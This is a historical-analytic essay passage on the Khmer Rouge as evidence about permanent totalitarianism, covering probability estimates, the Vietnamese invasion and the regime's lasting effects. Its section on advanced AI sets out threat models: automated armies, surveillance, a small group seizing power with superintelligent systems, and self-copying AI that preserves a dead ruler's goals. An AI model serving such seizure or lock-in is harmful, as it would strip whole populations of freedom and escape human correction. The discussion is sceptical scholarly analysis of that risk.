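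North Korea, Locard's other example of an extreme totalitarian state, is a better guide to what a lasting regime might look like. It has survived since 1948, about twenty times as long as Democratic Kampuchea. Althaus and colleagues attribute "only" a few hundred thousand deaths to it in recent decades, in a country of 26 million. Even half a million deaths over thirty years would be less than 0.1 per cent of the population a year, compared with more than 6 per cent in Cambodia. But nearly half of North Koreans are malnourished, and the state decides where they may go and what they may learn. It punishes dissent with forced labour, torture and execution in political prison camps.

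Whether a longer tyranny does more harm depends on how one counts harm. About eight million people lived under the Khmer Rouge for less than four years, which comes to about 30 million person-years of totalitarian rule. North Korea has accumulated well over a billion. An average year under the Khmer Rouge was far worse than an average year in North Korea, and there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of suffering against the other. But if hunger, fear and the loss of nearly all freedom count as harms in themselves, a milder regime can do more harm than a murderous one by lasting longer. The claim that a longer tyranny can do more harm is therefore still defensible, with North Korea as its main support.

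The Cambodian case offers little evidence about the role of technology because the Khmer Rouge used hardly any, though it does show that extreme oppression does not require advanced technology. The regime lacked a way to stay in power. 80,000 Hours thinks that advanced AI could provide one by helping rulers defeat foreign rivals, suppress resistance and keep their policies in force after their deaths.

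The conclusion about extinction needs two further assumptions, one of which is about scale. 80,000 Hours writes that for totalitarianism to ruin humanity's whole future, a regime must emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The Khmer Rouge did only the first, in a small and very poor country. The 80,000 Hours profile also considers a lesser disaster, in which a single large country falls under permanent totalitarian rule while the rest of the world stays free. A permanent Democratic Kampuchea would have been a smaller version of that, a catastrophe for Cambodians and their descendants that did not destroy the prospects of humanity as a whole.

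The other assumption is about value. People who think extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent a vast number of good lives will regard a permanent world tyranny as nearly as bad, even if life under it is barely worth living, because it would prevent those good lives too. People who give more weight to suffering may regard it as worse than extinction. The Cambodian evidence is relevant mostly to the second view, because it shows how miserable rulers can make the people they control. It is almost no help in judging how good the lost future would have been, which matters most on the first view.

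### Estimates of the probability

80,000 Hours offers what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the risk over roughly the next century. It puts the chance that future technology makes entrenchment possible at 25 per cent. The chance that a leader or group then tries to use it is also 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds is 5 per cent. The product is:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

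The profile's estimate is about 0.3 per cent, or one chance in 330. The three numbers behind it are judgements, and the profile describes its view of them as "pretty uncertain". It puts the last number low partly on the grounds that other countries and the regime's own subjects would probably resist. Small changes in these judgements make a large difference to the result. Doubling all three numbers, which would be reasonable, gives 2.5 per cent, eight times the original estimate.

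The economist Bryan Caplan gave a higher figure in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. If the risk is the same in every century, this is about 0.5 per cent a century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. But Caplan's estimate covers only a single government for the whole world, while the 80,000 Hours profile also considers the permanent loss of one large country to totalitarianism.

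Caplan also gives conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes in full. If the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality traits would move his estimate to 3 per cent if parents remained free to choose, and to 10 per cent under extensive government regulation. The number of countries affects his estimate most, because he thinks a world government would be especially exposed to totalitarian takeover and would have no rivals to bring it down.

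None of these probabilities comes from the Cambodian record. A neighbouring state ended Khmer Rouge rule, which is consistent with the importance Caplan gives to independent countries, but one case cannot show whether the right figure is 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. The case is more relevant to whether anyone would attempt total control if it became easier, since the Khmer Rouge attempted it with almost no resources. Even on that question, it is weak evidence for any particular number. The 80,000 Hours estimate is about a ruler using future technology to stay in power for ever, and the Khmer Rouge had neither the technology nor any visible plan for the distant future.

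### Fanaticism or form of government

Althaus and colleagues accept that totalitarian states have been exceptionally deadly, but they prefer to study the beliefs of the people who build them. They argue that fanaticism usually comes first. In their view, Hitler, Lenin and Mao were fanatics years before they held power, and they created totalitarian states because no other kind of state would let them carry out their plans. They also argue that as technology gives people more control over the world, the far future will depend less on accidents and natural forces and more on what powerful people want for its own sake. They expect that advanced AI could allow a fanatical individual or small group to do enormous harm without governing a state.

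Their figures cannot settle the choice between totalitarianism and fanaticism. For events since 1800 with more than 500,000 deaths from mass violence, they attribute 153 million deaths to totalitarian regimes and 174 million to fanatical actors. About 138 million deaths belong to both groups, or about nine in ten of those under totalitarian regimes. The remaining deaths slightly favour fanaticism, since about 36 million involved fanatical actors without a totalitarian state and at most 15 million involved a totalitarian state without fanatical motives. Cambodia doesn't help decide between the two, because it belongs in both groups and would make up only about 1 per cent of either total.

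The regime's history is more helpful than the totals. It supports the claim that fanaticism came first, because the Khmer Rouge began ruling villagers in this way during the civil war, before they had a state. Their treatment of the Vietnamese and the Cham also fits the view that the regime's rulers wanted to destroy certain people. Its institutions alone would not explain why it chose these groups.

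Deaths from hunger and overwork fit less easily into the account by Althaus and colleagues, which concentrates on intentional killing because it reveals most about what people want. They count the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famine of the Great Leap Forward, in which around 30 million people died, because they see it as the unintended result of delusional ideas about farming. In Cambodia, the ban on foraging resembles deliberate starvation, while the inflated rice targets look more like Mao's mistake. A strict count of intentional deaths might therefore leave out a large part of the Cambodian toll. Yet dogmatism, which Althaus and colleagues treat as a mark of fanaticism, helped cause those deaths, because leaders who believed their organisation could not make mistakes had little reason to check whether the reported harvests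 were real.

The Khmer Rouge could turn their convictions into mass death because they ran a state that controlled the country's food. After 1979 the same leaders held on in camps and forests near the Thai border, but without a state they could not do harm on anything like the same scale. Cambodia offers good support for the view that fanatics create totalitarian states, but less for the idea that one can study fanaticism with little attention to the form of government. If technology eventually allows a few people to do such harm without a state, Althaus and his co-authors will have the stronger argument, but the Cambodian case cannot test that prediction about AI.

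## Why the regime fell, and what its fall shows about permanence

The Khmer Rouge lost power because they attacked Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour, while killing many of their own commanders. Vietnam had about 50 million people, more than six times as many as Cambodia, and its army had decades of combat experience.

### The border war and the East Zone purge

The Cambodian and Vietnamese communist parties had been uneasy allies. The Khmer Rouge attacked Vietnamese units that were leaving Cambodia in January 1973. According to *The Third Indochina War* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history, they also deliberately took Phnom Penh before the Vietnamese took Saigon, to show that they could win without help. Skirmishes began along the border soon after the two victories. Talks made some progress at first, and Vietnam gave back an island it had seized, but the fighting grew much worse in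 1977 as Pol Pot's faction defeated its rivals in the party. A massacre took place at Châu Đốc, just inside Vietnam, on 30 April, and the Khmer Rouge attacked Tây Ninh province in September.

Fear of an imminent invasion does not explain these raids, because, as Kiernan points out, the regime had shown no sign of feeling threatened. The party's magazine declared in June 1976 that the enemy could not possibly attack, and Pol Pot said much the same in December.

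On 30 September 1977, Vietnam's leaders met to consider whether to help friendly forces inside Cambodia win power or to press Pol Pot to negotiate. Both options included an offensive by Vietnam's army. The army invaded eastern Cambodia on 25 December, came within 39 kilometres of Phnom Penh and then withdrew. The Khmer Rouge responded by breaking off diplomatic relations. The Cambodia Daily's *Whatever happened to Vietnam's forgotten veterans* reports that in April 1978 the Khmer Rouge killed almost 3,000 civilians in a Vietnamese village in less than two weeks.

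The party leadership now turned on the East Zone, which bordered Vietnam. Hun Sen, a 25-year-old regiment commander there, had already fled across the border in June 1977. *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia*, a collection of Kiernan's essays, uses 87 interviews to reconstruct what happened in the zone. Until 1977 Cambodians generally thought the East was the safest part of the country. One man expelled from Phnom Penh remembered the soldiers on the eastern bank of the river carrying babies and helping invalids ashore. A party report of December 1976 described the East as the only place where the labour force was "not feeble".

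In May 1978 troops from the centre and from two other zones moved in and killed most of the East Zone's party leaders within a week. Heng Samrin and Chea Sim led a mutiny in response, but it had failed by June. The centre's troops then began killing civilians. Kiernan, in *Rebel Revolutionaries*, estimates that by December they had massacred more than 100,000 of the zone's 1.7 million people, and possibly as many as 250,000, or between 6 and 15 per cent of its population. Heng Samrin escaped to Vietnam.

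### The invasion and Vietnam's motives

The failed mutiny left Vietnam with little hope that Cambodians would overthrow Pol Pot by themselves, and *The Third Indochina War* traces the decision to invade to this failure. By then, China backed Cambodia and the Soviet Union backed Vietnam. China had cut off aid to Vietnam in May 1978, and Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union on 3 November.

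Vietnam planned to attack on 4 January with 18 divisions, 600 armoured vehicles and up to 250,000 men, when the ground would be dry and the rice ready to harvest. The Khmer Rouge learned of the plan and struck across the border on 23 December, so Vietnam brought its invasion forward to Christmas Day. Khmer Rouge units inflicted heavy losses on Vietnamese armour as they retreated, but Phnom Penh fell on 7 January 1979 with almost no fighting. Three days later a new government took office under Heng Samrin.

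Historians disagree about why Vietnam invaded. In *Why Vietnam Invaded Cambodia*, Morris (1999) stresses political culture. According to *Indochina Without Americans*, a review of the book in The National Interest, he sees the Vietnamese as ideologues who needlessly made an enemy of China by siding with Moscow, and who assumed they had a right to guide the rest of Indochina. The reviewer thinks that repeated attacks by a hostile, Chinese-backed neighbour explain the invasion well enough.

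Path (2020), in *Vietnam's strategic thinking during the Third Indochina War*, argues that the invasion was rational. In his account, Vietnam's leaders wanted to cement their alliance with the Soviet Union, counter China and Cambodia, and resolve an economic crisis at home. The timing doesn't quite fit the first motive, because Vietnam and the Soviet Union signed their treaty seven weeks before the invasion, which makes the treaty look more like preparation for it. But the Soviet military presence in Vietnam did grow afterwards, as Path would expect.

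The journalist Nayan Chanda gives more weight to diplomacy. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Vietnam peninsula after the war* describes his book *Brother Enemy* as an account of the manoeuvring that led to Vietnam's invasion. The United States nearly established relations with Vietnam in 1977, but in October 1978 President Carter decided to put relations with China first. That left Vietnam more dependent on the Soviet Union and with less American goodwill to lose.

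These explanations are largely compatible. Border attacks gave Vietnam a reason to act, and the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union made a hostile Cambodia more dangerous to Vietnam. Older cultural differences explain much less. Verso Books' *Nationalism Painted Red* criticises the journalist Elizabeth Becker for tracing the war to a divide between Indian and Chinese civilisation, and that divide was too old to explain why war came in 1978. Rescuing Cambodians was not the main purpose of the invasion in any of these accounts.

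### The Khmer Rouge after 1979

Vietnam's leaders expected the world to forget about Cambodia within two weeks. Instead, China attacked Vietnam on 17 February 1979 to punish it, and kept its troops there for a month. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), made up of Vietnam's non-communist neighbours, worked with China to end Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia.

Democratic Kampuchea kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations although it no longer governed the country. From 1982 the Khmer Rouge shared the seat with royalists under Sihanouk and republicans under Son Sann. *សត្រូវមុខពីរនៅកម្ពុជា 1979-1985* (2024), an extract from Path's history, names China, the United States and ASEAN as the coalition's backers.

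The Khmer Rouge also fought on from bases near the Thai border. Vietnamese troops lost some of the goodwill they had earned by removing Pol Pot. Path's book, as quoted in Asian Review of Books, describes a "terrifying campaign" of arrests and torture against Cambodian officials in one province. Vietnam withdrew in 1989, and a Paris conference reached a settlement in 1991, but the Khmer Rouge boycotted the elections that followed and returned to war. Pol Pot died in April 1998. Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan surrendered that December, almost twenty years after losing Phnom Penh.

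### A regime that helped to destroy itself

The fall of Democratic Kampuchea is a serious problem for anyone who cites the regime as a warning about permanent tyranny. The regime perhaps went further than any other in controlling its subjects, but it lasted three years, eight months and twenty days by Locard's count, and its extremism helped bring it down. Leaders who think willpower can overcome any obstacle are likely to start wars they cannot win. If they also treat every doubt as treason, they will kill the officers they need to fight those wars. This argument implies that the most extreme regimes should be the least able to last.

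The Khmer Rouge attacked Phnom Penh in July 1973 without waiting for American bombing to end, although the US Congress had already ordered it to stop by 15 August. The National Interest's review cites intelligence that they wanted to prove they were not afraid of the United States. American bombing helped to defeat the attack. Chanda explains the later massacres in a similar way. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his *Brother Enemy*, he argues that the leadership hoped to build up its power very quickly through "purification", in time for an inevitable struggle with Vietnam. But the purge of the East Zone destroyed units on the border that Vietnam was about to cross.

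80,000 Hours lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: external competition, internal resistance and the "succession problem", in which such regimes tend to soften or collapse after a leader dies or steps down. In Cambodia the first two are hard to separate. The regime purged the East Zone because it feared Vietnamese influence, and the purge drove officers there to mutiny. Vietnam then drew on the survivors for the Cambodian leadership it installed. Vietnam could probably have taken Phnom Penh without their help, but the mutineers had no chance of overthrowing the regime on their own.

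Succession played no part in the regime's fall. Pol Pot was in his early fifties when he lost power and lived for another nineteen years, so without the invasion he might have ruled Cambodia until almost the end of the century.

The fall of the Khmer Rouge does not show that extreme regimes always destroy themselves. North Korea has lasted for generations, and the Khmer Rouge could have kept the communal kitchens and the prisons without raiding Vietnam. Their control over Cambodians did not itself provoke the Vietnamese invasion. The leaders' recklessness and suspicion linked the regime's extremity to its collapse, and these traits often accompany totalitarian rule but may not be essential to it.

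### Whether rescue would come again

Cambodians could not have counted on being rescued. Locard writes that refugees who reached Thailand were not believed at first, and that it took almost two years of similar stories to persuade the public abroad. He credits only one politician, the American senator George McGovern, with suggesting a rescue. Vietnam knew more than most governments, but while it still hoped to bring the Khmer Rouge under its guidance, it imprisoned and silenced people who fled there. It denounced the regime's crimes only after giving up that hope. Locard adds that Vietnam also legitimately wanted to protect its own villagers.

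Vietnam's first invasion is the clearest evidence that Vietnam was not trying to save Cambodians. Its troops turned back 39 kilometres from the capital, and it waited another year before invading again, which a government set on rescuing them would hardly have done. The penalties Vietnam faced after the second invasion gave other governments little reason to imitate it.

Under a world government, no neighbour could intervene, which is one reason Caplan thinks the number of independent countries matters so much. The Cambodian case suggests that a totalitarian world government would also face weaker resistance at home. Heng Samrin and Hun Sen survived because they could cross a border to a government willing to arm their side, and rebels against a world state would have no other country to flee to.

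But rivalry between countries has its own dangers. Schliesser points out that MacAskill, in arguing against world government, praises military rivalry for encouraging innovation only two chapters after warning that a war between great powers could lead to human extinction. In Cambodia, rivalry between states brought down the Khmer Rouge, but it also led to the American bombing that helped them recruit and the Chinese support that kept them fighting after 1979.

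### What advanced AI could change

80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could weaken all three forces on its list. A state with much better AI than its rivals might defeat them or frighten them into submission, which would remove external competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow large enough for this. Suppose two countries follow the same path of economic growth, but one is a year ahead. If output doubles every ten years, the leader will always be about 7 per cent richer. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output will eventually double in a year or less, and the leader will then be at least twice as rich.

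AI could also make internal resistance much harder, because surveillance and lie detection might expose a plot before it spread, and autonomous weapons would not refuse orders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might succeed without them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), imagine a single person with millions of superintelligent systems "all helping them seize power".

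Such tools might have corrected some of the weaknesses that ruined the Khmer Rouge. The East Zone's officers could mutiny because soldiers followed them, and a ruler with an automated army would not face that kind of mutiny. Reliable lie detection might have spared the loyal officials whom tortured prisoners named, and left the party stronger. But better information helps only a ruler who is willing to act on it, and it would not have made Pol Pot cautious. The Khmer Rouge could already tell without AI that Vietnam had the larger army.

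As for succession, a dictator could instruct an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after his death. 80,000 Hours recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* as the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could entrench control this way. In it, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans in every area would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years. Software can be copied exactly, whereas human successors reinterpret what they inherit. The system could keep many copies of itself, use error correction to repair any that changed, and move to new hardware as the old wore out.

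An evolutionary psychologist challenges this in an online discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* He argues that an AI with fixed values would be brittle, because the people it oppressed would keep adapting until they found a weakness. An AI that changed its values could keep up with them, but then the original regime would not be permanent. An AI might escape this dilemma by keeping the same goals while constantly changing its methods. One commenter replies that AI could also develop too fast for human evolution to matter. Evolution is also slow enough that a tyranny could last many centuries, which would be stable by most definitions.

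None of this shows that such a regime is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why every means of correcting it would fail. There is better evidence that AI can assist repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that features such as centralised data and weak oversight can support authoritarian practices even when the AI is not very advanced or accurate. This finding does not show that AI could make a regime permanent. *Here Are The Pathways* acknowledges that there has been little empirical work on AI-enabled coups.

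The Khmer Rouge ruled a small, poor country and had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Their main ally attacked Vietnam afterwards but did not defend Phnom Penh. Their quick defeat therefore offers little reassurance about a great power, and even less about AI systems that do not yet govern anyone. It also does not support the prediction that such systems would make tyranny permanent. The case does suggest that the three forces are not independent safeguards, since the loss of one can weaken another.

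### Political violence as a remedy

The invasion is also hard to reconcile with "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour", a slogan from *What We Owe the Future* that Schliesser quotes when he criticises the book's treatment of political violence. Vietnam ended Khmer Rouge rule by force, and another year of that rule, at its average death rate, would have meant roughly half a million more deaths.

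The invasion had serious consequences, including China's attack on Vietnam, a long civil war and the abuses of the occupation. Even so, it is hard to believe that Cambodians would have been better off under the Khmer Rouge. MacAskill could fairly reply that his slogan is advice to campaigners, who do not command armies, and that violence brought the Khmer Rouge to power. This is a good defence of the advice, but it does not answer Schliesser's criticism of how the book explains the end of slavery. A theory of how terrible institutions become permanent needs to explain how they have ended, and in Cambodia they ended because of a war fought largely for other reasons.

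### Effects that outlasted the regime

A regime can do damage that outlasts it. Kampong Speu, west of Phnom Penh, provides unusually good evidence of this. The Khmer Rouge divided the province along National Road 4, so neighbouring villages came under different rulers. Mok, who headed the Southwest Zone, was among the most ruthless regional leaders, while Chou Chet, who ran the West Zone, was less violent towards educated people and officials of earlier governments. The land and climate were similar on both sides of the road, so a sharp difference between nearby villages on opposite sides probably reflects the difference in rule.

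In 2011 the share of poor households was about four percentage points, or roughly a fifth, higher on Mok's side than on the other. Villages there also gave off less light at night, a common proxy for economic activity. In 1998 people there had about a year less schooling on average. The loss was concentrated among those who had been of school age under the Khmer Rouge, and it seems to have affected the next generation too, since young children on Mok's side were more often underweight. There was no such difference across another main road that ran entirely through Mok's territory, so the road itself is an unlikely cause. The comparison probably understates the total damage, because people on Chou Chet's side also suffered severe repression.

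*State Repression, Exit, and Voice* (Bühler and Madestam, 2023) studies the political effects of the killings. It uses differences in rainfall, because the Khmer Rouge might have chosen their targets by political loyalty, which would distort a direct comparison of places with more and fewer killings. Where unusually good rain raised the rice yield, the regime sent more forced labourers, and more of them died. Rainfall is unlikely to have depended on local politics, and rain in the same months of other years between 1951 and 2017 had no comparable effect.

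Communes with more killings later voted more heavily against the ruling Cambodian People's Party. Eight additional mass graves of 50 victims each were associated with an opposition vote share five percentage points higher in 2013. People in these communes also expressed stronger support for democracy, but they trusted others less and took less part in community organisations. Bühler and Madestam's explanation is that the ballot is secret, so people who have learned to value pluralism and to fear expressing dissent can vote against the government while avoiding public activity that might reveal their views.

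The effects were similar among survivors and people born later, which suggests that Cambodians passed them on. Memorials and an annual day of remembrance seem to have helped, since the effects on voting and civic life were stronger where the weather was dry enough to hold the outdoor ceremonies.

Bühler and Madestam find no link between repression and present-day education or wealth, while villages on either side of National Road 4 differ in both but hardly at all in trust between neighbours. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that the two studies measure different kinds of repression. Many of the labourers who died in the rice fields came from elsewhere, and the survivors went home, so people in the surrounding villages remembered the killings but had not necessarily lost their own educated neighbours. In Kampong Speu, the two sides of the road differed in how harshly Mok and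 Chou Chet treated educated people.

The ruling party that these voters opposed has roots in the regime. Hun Sen, who led the party for decades, was the young commander who fled to Vietnam in 1977. He, Heng Samrin and Chea Sim returned behind the Vietnamese army and took high office. They did not restore the common kitchens or abolish money again, but former Khmer Rouge officers continued to govern Cambodia long after the regime fell.
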